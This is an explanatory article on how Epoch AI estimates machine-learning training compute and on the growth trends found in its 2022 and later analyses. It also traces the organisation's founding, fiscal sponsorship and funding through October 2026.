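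The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from models whose papers give enough information to use both methods, and most papers are less well documented. One reader on LessWrong suggested testing the methods on an open model such as GPT-J, for which it should be possible to find the exact number of operations. One of the people who wrote the guide replied that they had thought so too, but that profilers had proved too unreliable.

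In their paper on compute trends, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two. To calculate the uncertainty of growth rates, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one-half and two. This allows for mistakes that differ from one model to the next, but not for a mistake that affects many models in the same direction, such as assuming too low a utilisation rate for every recent system.

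### What the total leaves out

Developers usually train many versions of a model before they settle on one. The guide recommends counting all the training that went into the final version, including any earlier model it builds on, and leaving out experiments and failed attempts. This is partly for a practical reason, since papers seldom report the compute spent on those. The final run is also what another team would need to repeat to reproduce the result.

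The compute that an estimate of training compute leaves out can be much larger than the compute it counts. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A training compute figure therefore describes a model much better than it describes what the developer paid to create it.

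### Other collections and the appeal to developers

Sevilla and colleagues avoided estimating every system from scratch by adding parts of three other groups' records to their dataset, with permission. The Akronomicon, run by the French company LightOn, ranked very large models. Computer Progress recorded performance and training compute on common benchmarks, and AI Tracker described what recent models could do. The team also searched literature reviews, historical accounts and Papers With Code, a website that links papers to software. They explained each compute estimate in a note on its spreadsheet cell. By early 2022 readers had suggested few corrections, perhaps because there were few mistakes or because few people had checked.

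In 2023 members of the team published *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* that asked developers to supply the numbers themselves. It found that none of the papers that had won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 clearly stated its training compute. The organisers of one of these conferences, NeurIPS, encouraged authors to report compute, but usually asked only for hardware details.

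The piece argued that researchers need to know a model's training compute to repeat an experiment or to judge whether a better result came from a better method or a bigger budget. Governments could use the figure to decide which models need a safety review, since developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they know what a model can do. The piece called for papers to state the number of FLOP in the final run and the number format, and did not accept training time and hardware as a substitute. It also asked the makers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax, the main software packages for machine learning, to add a tool that measures compute automatically.

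*Please Report Your Compute* blamed the lack of published compute figures on missing tools and habits. That is plausible for academic papers, but large companies had begun to withhold the information deliberately. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. *Please Report Your Compute* relied on an outside estimate for GPT-4 of up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

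### Estimates for closed models

Epoch AI still uses the two methods from 2022, and now assumes utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. For a closed model, staff may also have to guess the inputs. They can infer the type of chip from the company and the year, and take the training time from news reports or similar models.

When even that is impossible, they estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. They then use the curve to estimate how much compute a model with the closed model's score probably needed. They combine the estimates from many benchmarks, check them by leaving out some of the scores, and adjust for anything known about the developer's resources.

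This assumes that the closed model learned roughly as much from each operation as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer had found a more efficient way to train, the estimate would be too high. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only comparison models that were at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because they were calculated from that relationship.

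Each entry has a label for its uncertainty. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90 per cent confidence intervals:

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the figure, or only the utilisation rate is missing |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | MedBERT, a medical language model: known chip and training time, unknown number format |
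| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | GPT-4: training time and hardware known only from secondhand reports |

Even the most certain label allows a wider margin than the factor of two that the team expected for most entries in 2022. Applied to the figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the speculative range runs from about 10²⁴ FLOP, three times GPT-3's compute, to nearly 10²⁷. An entry's label can make its compute estimate look less certain than it is, because the label reflects whichever is least certain of the entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size. Epoch AI's graphs mark speculative entries with a small question mark.

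An entry can also have no compute figure, which matters most for the newest models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, the record would by then have been well above 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI had either a lower estimate or none for every model released after Grok 4, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the leading models of 2026. A report listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page measures how quickly both respond to long prompts, which any customer can time, but customers cannot observe training compute.

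Missing compute figures also affect which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, so a closed model with no compute estimate cannot qualify, however capable it is.

Epoch AI has since begun to estimate compute for whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a dataset, launched on 9 September 2026, on how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Working out a particular model's training compute from such a total would still require knowing what share went into its final training run, and companies rarely publish that either.

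## What the compute spreadsheet showed in 2022

In February 2022, a month after the guide to estimating compute, Sevilla and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They had collected training compute for 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used for *AI and compute*. They found that compute had doubled roughly every 20 months until 2010 and roughly every six months since then. They also argued that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015 and started a third era. Later data have supported the six-month figure but not the third era.

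### From a line to a doubling time

As with the parameter counts, the team fitted straight lines to the logarithms of compute, a method known as log-linear regression. The slope of such a line is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Doubling is an increase of log₁₀(2), or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / slope

A slope of 0.6 gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / 0.6, or 6.0 months. The team reported 5.7 months because it used the unrounded slope, which must have been about 0.63.

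| Period and systems | Number | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The team calculated the intervals by drawing 1,000 samples from its own data, with some systems repeated and others left out, and fitting a line to each sample. It had already removed five systems that used far less compute than others of their time, many of them from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek. It kept the unusually large ones to study the models that advance the field.

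For the period before 2010, the paper gives a doubling time of 21.3 months in its main results, roughly 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. The 18 may come from using the slope rounded to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, since 12 × 0.301 / 0.2 is 18.1. Rounding matters more for slow trends, and any doubling time between about 14 and 24 months gives a slope that rounds to 0.2. All three figures lie within the interval, which is wide because the line is fitted to only 19 systems over 58 years.

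A similar slip appears in the main results, where the regular-scale trend rises from 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 to 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, a doubling only about once a year. Another table in the paper gives the end point as 2 × 10²², which fits the stated rate. In a summary on Epoch AI's site, Sevilla and colleagues write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years gives a factor of about 40 million, so the larger figure presumably comes from comparing some of the smallest systems of 2010 with the largest of 2022. Moore's law would have produced only 64-fold growth over the same period.

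The change around 2010 is the best-supported result. The intervals before and after it are far apart, and the change also appears among record-setting systems alone, whose doubling time fell from 19.9 months to 7.2. Compute started to grow faster in 2010 but did not jump. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 as the start of deep learning over the more common 2012, the year of AlexNet, because researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors since at least 2006, and because deep networks were setting records at reading handwritten digits by 2010. The choice makes almost no difference to the doubling time for all models, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012.

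### Which models counted as large-scale

The third era begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The team thought that companies had started to spend much more on a few flagship projects, while other models continued along the old trend. At the start of 2016, the team's trend line for the compute used by large-scale models is more than a thousand times higher than its line for regular models. Compute grows faster for the regular models, so the gap shrinks to about thirtyfold by 2022. If both trends had continued, the lines would have met around 2027.

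The team picked out the large-scale models by eye on a chart and then looked for a rule that would reproduce its choice. The rule uses a Z-value:

Z = (logarithm of the model's compute − average for models of about the same date) / standard deviation for those models

A model from 2016 or later counted as large-scale if its training compute, on a log scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. For example, if that average was 10²⁰ FLOP and the standard deviation was two orders of magnitude, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

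On LessWrong, a reader called StellaAthena found the category suspicious. It looked to her as if the team had taken a handful of the most expensive models each year and given them a different label. She asked why it left out Turing-NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions. Sevilla replied that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience", and listed thirteen models that could reasonably go on either side, including three of her four. He still believed that budgets for flagship models had jumped around 2016. The team then added a test with lower thresholds to the paper:

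| Threshold | Large-scale systems, out of 83 | Share expected from a single bell curve | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 (24%) | 22% | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 (31%) | 27% | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 (39%) | 29% | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The team pointed out that the growth rates hardly depend on the threshold. But the test assumes there are two groups, and any threshold will divide a single group into an upper and a lower part.

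The third column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of models that would exceed each threshold if their compute followed one bell curve around the trend. At the team's preferred threshold, the actual share is almost the same as this estimate. If the models formed two groups, few should lie between them, but twelve lie between 0.54 and 0.76, where a single bell curve would put about six. With so few models, this difference could be chance, but it does not support a boundary there.

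The difference in growth rates is also uncertain. At the threshold of 0.76, the interval for large-scale models (7.6 to 21.9 months) overlaps with the interval for regular ones (4.6 to 8.5 months). Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

### Whether the third era survives other tests

Counting only systems that set a record for training compute avoids the threshold, and the slower growth then largely disappears. Record-setters doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely. (The text of the same appendix gives a doubling time of one year for the later period, so it may describe an earlier version of the analysis.) There is still a jump of two to three orders of magnitude between the two trend lines, which is evidence for a sudden increase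 in budgets but not for a new, slower trend. Each period has only seven systems, and the team repeated Sevilla's earlier warning that outliers can distort a trend in records.

Two of the outliers are versions of AlphaGo from 2017. In the team's spreadsheet, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. No model passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. GPT-3 fell slightly short by the team's estimates, although Lyzhov's had put it 1.5 times higher. Leaving out both AlphaGo versions shortens the doubling time of the later record-setters to 7.5 months and raises the share of variation the line explains from 66 to 93 per cent. Sevilla was sympathetic to the view that these two systems did not belong to the trend.

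The early part of the large-scale trend depends heavily on game-playing programs, and the later part consists mostly of language models. When the team analysed each domain separately, growth was least regular in games. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. For games the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval ran from minus 4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means that compute fell over time in some of the resampled data.

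The case for treating large-scale models as a separate category rested partly on their training costs. Outside estimates put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft II program) at $12 million, and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. The team considered these figures rough and said it could not tell whether such projects were different in kind or continued an existing trend. Each later project cost less than the one before, so the estimates fit an exceptional effort around AlphaGo at least as well as a lasting change.

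The team suggested several reasons why growth among the largest models might have slowed:

- a worldwide chip shortage from 2020 to 2022, during which graphics processors sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria
- the difficulty of building computer systems for very large training runs
- limits on budgets
- large models that companies had not disclosed

The chip shortage cannot explain why nobody clearly passed AlphaGo Zero in 2018 or 2019. The other reasons could apply to those years, but the team had no data to test them.

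### Why OpenAI and Lyzhov disagreed

OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and Lyzhov had found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. The team attributed both results to small samples and to the assumption of a single trend, which mixed large-scale and regular models. Its own data suggest that the choice of dates mattered more. Between AlexNet and AlphaZero, the team had 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and still found a doubling time of 3.7 months when it analyzed them all together.

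The doubling time was 4.5 months over the next four years, but 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall rate can be slower than the rate in either part because the two trend lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the later line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A burst of very large systems at the end of OpenAI's period had pulled the earlier line upwards, and most models that followed were smaller.

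Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain this as two trends, partly because a single fast trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. But the slowdown also appears in the large-scale models alone. In the team's own figures, the compute used to train those models doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards.

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, looked only at the largest training runs. He counted about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 and less than one between 2018 and 2021. He calculated that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required an experiment with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Ten more doublings from the 2018 level would have required an even larger experiment, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero was already well above the trend line.

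A series of records depends on very few estimates, and the comments on Lyzhov's post show how much one of them can matter. He put AlphaStar at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. A reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have roughly continued OpenAI's trend, with no slowdown in 2019. It assumed 600 agents, the separate players that DeepMind trained against one another, each using 16 of Google's chips for 14 days. Lyzhov thought this calculation was based on a misreading of DeepMind's blog post. He used figures from a later paper, which gave 12 agents, each using 32 circuit boards for 44 days. Another reader then noticed that he had confused the boards with the chips on them, and reduced the estimate to 6 × 10²². The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest.

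### What replaced the result

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses them to estimate that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The estimate from the 2022 data was 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months. StellaAthena had worried that a different sample would give a different result, but the overall trend was similar.

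The growth estimate did change for the largest models. In the 2022 paper, the compute of large-scale models had grown only 2.3-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI has since replaced the Z-value rule with its current top-ten definition of frontier models, whose compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period. Any cut-off between the top five and the top twenty gives nearly the same rate.

Epoch AI again found a break in the trend, but placed it around 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. After the break, growth at the frontier slowed to 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold if the two large AlphaGo systems are included. A possible explanation, in which Epoch AI was not confident, is that early deep learning experiments were small for the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. The method allowed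 for only one break after 2010, so it does not rule out an earlier jump in budgets. Still, the recommended summary became a single rate of 4- to 5-fold a year for both notable and frontier models.

Epoch AI checked this rate by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and extrapolating to the largest models of 2023. The same calculation can test the older estimates:

| Doubling time assumed from GPT-3 onwards | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
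|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5.7 months (regular-scale trend, 2022) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 9.9 months (large-scale trend, 2022) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 24 months (shortest that fits Lyzhov's finding) | 8 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The rate the team had found for ordinary models turned out to fit the largest ones. The large-scale trend, which should have applied to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, gives compute totals for them that are six to nine times too low. OpenAI and Google have not published the real figures, and the ordinary-model trend's close match is partly luck, but the other trends' errors are large enough to be evidence against them.

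The figures have changed little since then. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put compute growth for notable models at 4.4-fold a year in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4- to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate uses the top five language models, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2024 figure. Its most recent part is less certain because compute estimates are lacking for the leading models of 2026.

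Epoch AI no longer organises its results by the three eras. Its later work still includes the change around 2010, but neither the 2024 article nor the current trends page has a separate era for large-scale models. In the summary of the 2022 paper on its site, Epoch AI calls the division one of the paper's "more speculative contributions", and a note at the top links to the 2024 article for newer results.

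### How the data became known

Much of the paper's influence in 2022 came from its data. The team released the spreadsheet with an interactive chart, so others could reuse the numbers without accepting the paper's division into eras. Academic authors soon combined the numbers with OpenAI's in their own charts. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists three places that had featured the work: Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems; The Economist; and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

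The timing helped, because in June 2022 The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) introduced general readers to the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its first paragraph brought up the amount of computation behind AI by describing a computer that the British chip designer Graphcore planned to build.

Readers on LessWrong wanted to know what had caused the growth. One suggested measuring machine learning's share of all the world's computing, to separate the effect of better computers in general from that of new machines built for AI. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, liked the idea but thought the world's total capacity was too hard to estimate. He replied that the team was instead studying how many operations a dollar buys, which would show how much of the growth came from better hardware and how much from higher spending.

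## How a volunteer project became a funded organisation

Jaime Sevilla was a doctoral student on a European Union grant when he, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released the first dataset in June 2021. A year later he was director of Epoch AI, which had seven founders and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. By October 2026 the same funder had given it nearly $48 million.

### Why they started

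Sevilla grew up near Madrid and studied mathematics and computer engineering at the city's Complutense University. Henshall (2024) recounts in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a Time magazine profile, that Sevilla returned to his old school in his first year to give a talk on rationality and AI, which Villalobos attended as a pupil. In 2020 Sevilla began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen. Pandemic restrictions kept him at home, which gave him time to think about where the field was going. He told Henshall he was surprised to find that nobody was systematically analysing trends in machine learning. He and Villalobos began reading papers and recording data in their spare time.

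OpenAI had in fact done so in 2018, but Sevilla and Villalobos made a broader collection and kept it up to date. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Sevilla recalled being frustrated that people discussed AI progress without numbers when there were already plenty of systems to study.

Tamay Besiroglu, who joined later and became associate director, had a similar complaint. On *Epoch After Hours*, the organisation's podcast, he says that academics studied narrow questions carefully, while people who thought about the long-term future of AI relied on loose analogies with evolution or the brain. He wanted to study the long-term future with the same care as the academics.

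The founders gave these accounts years later, when they already knew the project had succeeded. Their June 2021 post had the more modest aim of helping to distinguish progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models. It proposed more data and more collaborators as next steps and did not mention an organisation.

### Who did the work, and on whose money

In that post, Epoch AI's future founders acknowledged a Marie Curie grant that supported Sevilla through NL4XAI, a European programme that trained doctoral students to make AI systems explain themselves in ordinary language. The spreadsheet was a side project. They also thanked the Spanish effective altruism community for creating a space where such projects could start. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and some of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest risks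 to humanity.

Sevilla paused his PhD and appealed for volunteers before the team published its best-known paper, which presented its results on compute. Time originally reported that he did so after publication, but later corrected the article.

By early 2022 the dataset had nine credited contributors: Sevilla, Villalobos, Cerón, Matthew Burtell, Lennart Heim, Amogh Nanjajjar, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. They worked from several countries, and most had other commitments. The compute paper lists six different affiliations for its six authors, in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States. Heim did some of his work during a summer fellowship in 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme on threats to human survival. The team set up a website for the data, called ML Progress.

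The compute paper's acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy as Sevilla's funder, so the grantmaker was supporting him personally before the organisation existed and before the paper made the project known. Henshall writes that the paper then attracted a lot of attention online, which encouraged Sevilla to look for donors. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives the same sequence. The attention may well have persuaded the team to found an organisation and helped it to raise money, but it did not introduce Sevilla to Open Philanthropy, his main funder.

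### The founding in April 2022

The volunteers held their first retreat in April 2022. According to Henshall, they decided there to form an organisation and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. They announced the organisation in June. Six of the seven founders had written the compute paper together, and the seventh, Edu Roldán, was a software developer who maintained the website.

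| Founder | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | Mathematics and computer science; doctoral student at Aberdeen |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | Research at MIT and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; strategy for Metaculus, a forecasting website |
| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Mathematics and computer science; former software engineer |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | Physics degree from the University of St Andrews |
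| Edu Roldán | Senior software engineer | Software development |
| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | University of Tübingen; models of when advanced AI will arrive |

Some of these descriptions may date from after the founding, because Epoch AI has updated the biographies on its own copy of the announcement. In that copy, Heim is at RAND, an American think tank, while an older version from Epoch AI lists the Oxford post. In both, he advises Epoch AI on what its findings mean for policy but has his main job elsewhere. The older version also lists Jenny Xiao, a research fellow who was not a founder. She was a doctoral candidate at Columbia University who studied the AI industries of the United States and China.

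Epoch AI named two outside advisers, Tom Davidson and Neil Thompson. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy and had written one of the two forecasting models that Ho had recently explained on the team's website. Thompson, an MIT researcher, had argued in 2020 that deep learning's need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving, which would make further progress increasingly hard to afford.

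The announcement originally mentioned MIT as well. Epoch AI later removed the reference, explaining that it worked with individual researchers there but was not allowed to use the university's name in a way that implied a partnership. The copy on its own website now names Thompson without his employer.

The announcement therefore mentioned Open Philanthropy twice, as Davidson's employer and as a close collaborator. The other collaborator was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018 to inform the decisions of charities and funders. Its AI governance team worked with Epoch AI on research, and another part of it gave the new organisation a legal home.

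### Working under a sponsor

Setting up a charity takes time, and until one exists a project has no legal body that can sign contracts, employ people or receive a large grant. A fiscal sponsor lends the project its legal status. The sponsor receives the grant, pays staff and suppliers from it, keeps the accounts and files the required reports, while the project's leaders decide what work to do.

Rethink Priorities had just begun to offer this service widely. When it announced its Special Projects programme, it had grown in four years from the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to nearly fifty, and it considered operations one of its strengths. It listed five projects, including Epoch. Rethink Priorities chose projects for the programme that it wanted to see happen.

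In a testimonial for Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, Sevilla wrote that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without the team, which had saved it hundreds of hours of administrative work. Testimonials on a provider's own website are always favourable, but the point about hiring is plausible because Epoch's director had until recently been a PhD student, and in June 2022 Epoch had announced that it would fill two to four full-time positions that summer, at salaries from $60,000 for junior staff to $80,000 for senior staff.

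### The first grant and the first year

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Epoch in June 2022. The grant was $1,960,000 for "general support", which meant that Epoch could decide how to spend it. A year earlier, the volunteer project had capped its rewards for corrections and new entries to its first dataset at $600.

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as an organisation that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. It classifies the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which shows that the funder regarded better information about AI progress as part of its work on AI risk. It does not explain why Open Philanthropy chose this amount or what it expected in return.

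Epoch AI had 13 staff by the time it published its *2022 impact report*. Many worked part-time, and the total was equivalent to nine full-time employees according to the web version, or eleven according to the full report. In the report, Epoch AI asked donors for $6.07 million over two years, about $2.64 million for October 2023 to September 2024 and $3.42 million for the following twelve months. Since the requested funding would start in October 2023, Epoch AI presumably expected its existing money to last until then, about sixteen months after the first grant.

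Epoch AI revised these figures on 14 February 2023, after receiving some donations and changing its budget. That month Open Philanthropy gave it $188,558 for "worldview investigations", research on the big questions about AI that affect how a grantmaker should spend its money. In April Open Philanthropy gave another $6,922,565, about $850,000 more than Epoch AI had requested from all donors combined. It now expected the work to help forecast the economic effects of advanced AI as well as its development, a slightly broader reason than it had given in 2022.

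The larger budget did not lead to a rapid increase in staff. When Henshall's profile appeared in June 2024, Epoch AI had 13 employees, the same number as in its first report, although more of them may have been working full-time by then. Judging by later figures, the organisation spent about $2.9 million in 2024, close to what it had planned. It expanded substantially in 2025, when it spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff.

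### Becoming an independent charity

Epoch AI left Rethink Priorities in early 2025 and became an independent 501(c)(3) charity, a status that exempts it from US income tax and lets American donors deduct their gifts. Its report on that year (Epoch AI, 2026) gives no exact date, but public filings show that the move took some time to prepare.

Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc. had been formed in Delaware by 2 December 2024, when it filed the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), a form on which companies name their officers. The form listed Besiroglu as chief executive, Davidson as vice-president, Sevilla as treasurer, and Maria de la Lama Laviada as secretary and chief financial officer. These legal offices did not match people's everyday jobs, since Sevilla was still the director.

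The new company did very little in its first year. Its 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, is marked as an initial return and shows that the company began the year with no money. It received $180,010, of which $100,000 was payment for services and the rest donations, and spent $84,231. It paid its officers nothing, and they reported working one to four hours a week for it.

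Epoch AI said that the $10.3 million it raised in 2025 was 40 per cent more than the year before, which implies that the organisation as a whole raised about $7.4 million in 2024. The company's income was only 2 to 3 per cent of that, so nearly all the money must still have gone through the sponsor. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* still lists Epoch among the seven projects that the charity sponsored or incubated in 2024, which had a combined forecast spending of $6.45 million. If that total included Epoch AI's $2.9 million, Epoch AI accounted for almost half of it. Another of the seven was Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that Hobbhahn had gone on to co-found.

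Epoch AI got its own board of directors when it became independent. In January 2026 the members were Sevilla, de la Lama, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model had created much of the demand for the data. Besiroglu, nominally the company's first chief executive, was not a member. Two of the four directors had worked for Open Philanthropy, the main funder. Davidson was there when he became an adviser to Epoch AI, and Cotra was there when she built her model.

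### Grants up to October 2026

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more since the organisation began. Nine came from Open Philanthropy, or Coefficient Giving as it is now called:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
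| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability for AI |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of AI data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

The October 2026 grant is almost as large as the previous eight combined. It is about four and a half times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, though the list does not show how many years it is meant to cover.

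The date of the fourth grant is uncertain. Epoch AI places it in April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025 for exactly the same amount, to be paid over two years. Good Ventures funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so its record deserves some weight. But Epoch AI's other figures support the earlier date. The donations it lists for 2025 already total almost $10 million, and another $4.1 million would put the total well above the $10.3 million it reports raising that year. Epoch AI left its sponsor around the later date, so Good Ventures may have recorded the grant again when the new charity took it over, but neither organisation has published an explanation.

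Other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the most, $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provides much of that fund's money, personally gave another $600,000. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 for a trial of a new benchmark. Sentinel Bio paid $165,000 for work on AI models in biology. Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000 in March 2023, was the first listed donor other than Open Philanthropy. Girish Sastry, who had advised the volunteers in 2021, gave $100,000 in December 2025 for research on robotics.

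| Period | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | $13.20 million | $0.18 million | 98.7% |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million | 86.1% |
| January to October 2026 | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 97.6% |
| Whole period | $47.85 million | $2.21 million | 95.6% |

The shares are based on Epoch AI's dates, but using a different date for the disputed grant would not change the overall figure. The organisation seemed to be finding a wider range of donors in 2025, until the October 2026 grant restored the earlier pattern. Its reliance on one funder later became a subject of dispute.

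Coefficient Giving's true share of donations is slightly below 95.6 per cent, because the list leaves out small gifts and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, towards a set of unsolved mathematical problems for AI. Its share of all income is lower still, since Epoch AI also earns money from commissioned work. Epoch AI carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government and the investment firm Sequoia. It does not publish what each client paid. It has reported a combined total only for 2025, when it raised $10.3 million from donors and clients. Coefficient Giving's two grants made up about 83 per cent of that total.

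## How the data was meant to improve forecasts of transformative AI

In its founding announcement of June 2022, Epoch AI said that the core questions for AI strategy were "when and how" transformative AI will arrive, and that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed answers. The "how" includes the speed of the change, since a transition that takes months would leave far less time to make AI systems safe than one that takes decades. The founders thought that progress on either question required a proper field of AI forecasting, with shared data and tools.

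They planned two strands of research. One would collect data on trends in machine learning, explain them and extrapolate them, and the other would build forecasting models with methods from economics and statistics. They would use the trends to set values in the models, and the models to decide which trends were worth measuring. The biological anchors model already indicated some trends to measure, since three of its four inputs are rates of change (in the price of computation, in spending and in algorithms). Epoch AI had published a study of each by the end of January 2023.

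### The price of computation

Cotra assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. Earlier measurements of the doubling time for graphics processors (GPUs) ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. For Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu combined two existing lists to cover 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed by its price and fitted a line to the logarithms of the results.

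Speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95 per cent interval 2.24 to 2.72), or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. For the chips that offered the best value each month, it doubled every 2.95 years. For chips that appeared in notable machine learning papers, it doubled every 2.07 years, but there were only 26 of them, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that laboratories had started to buy better chips. They released their code but could not publish the data.

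Replacing Cotra's assumption with this measurement would have barely changed the forecast. She had thought that the doubling time was three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and that prices would start to fall faster by about 2025, but in Epoch AI's data they had been falling at that faster rate all along.

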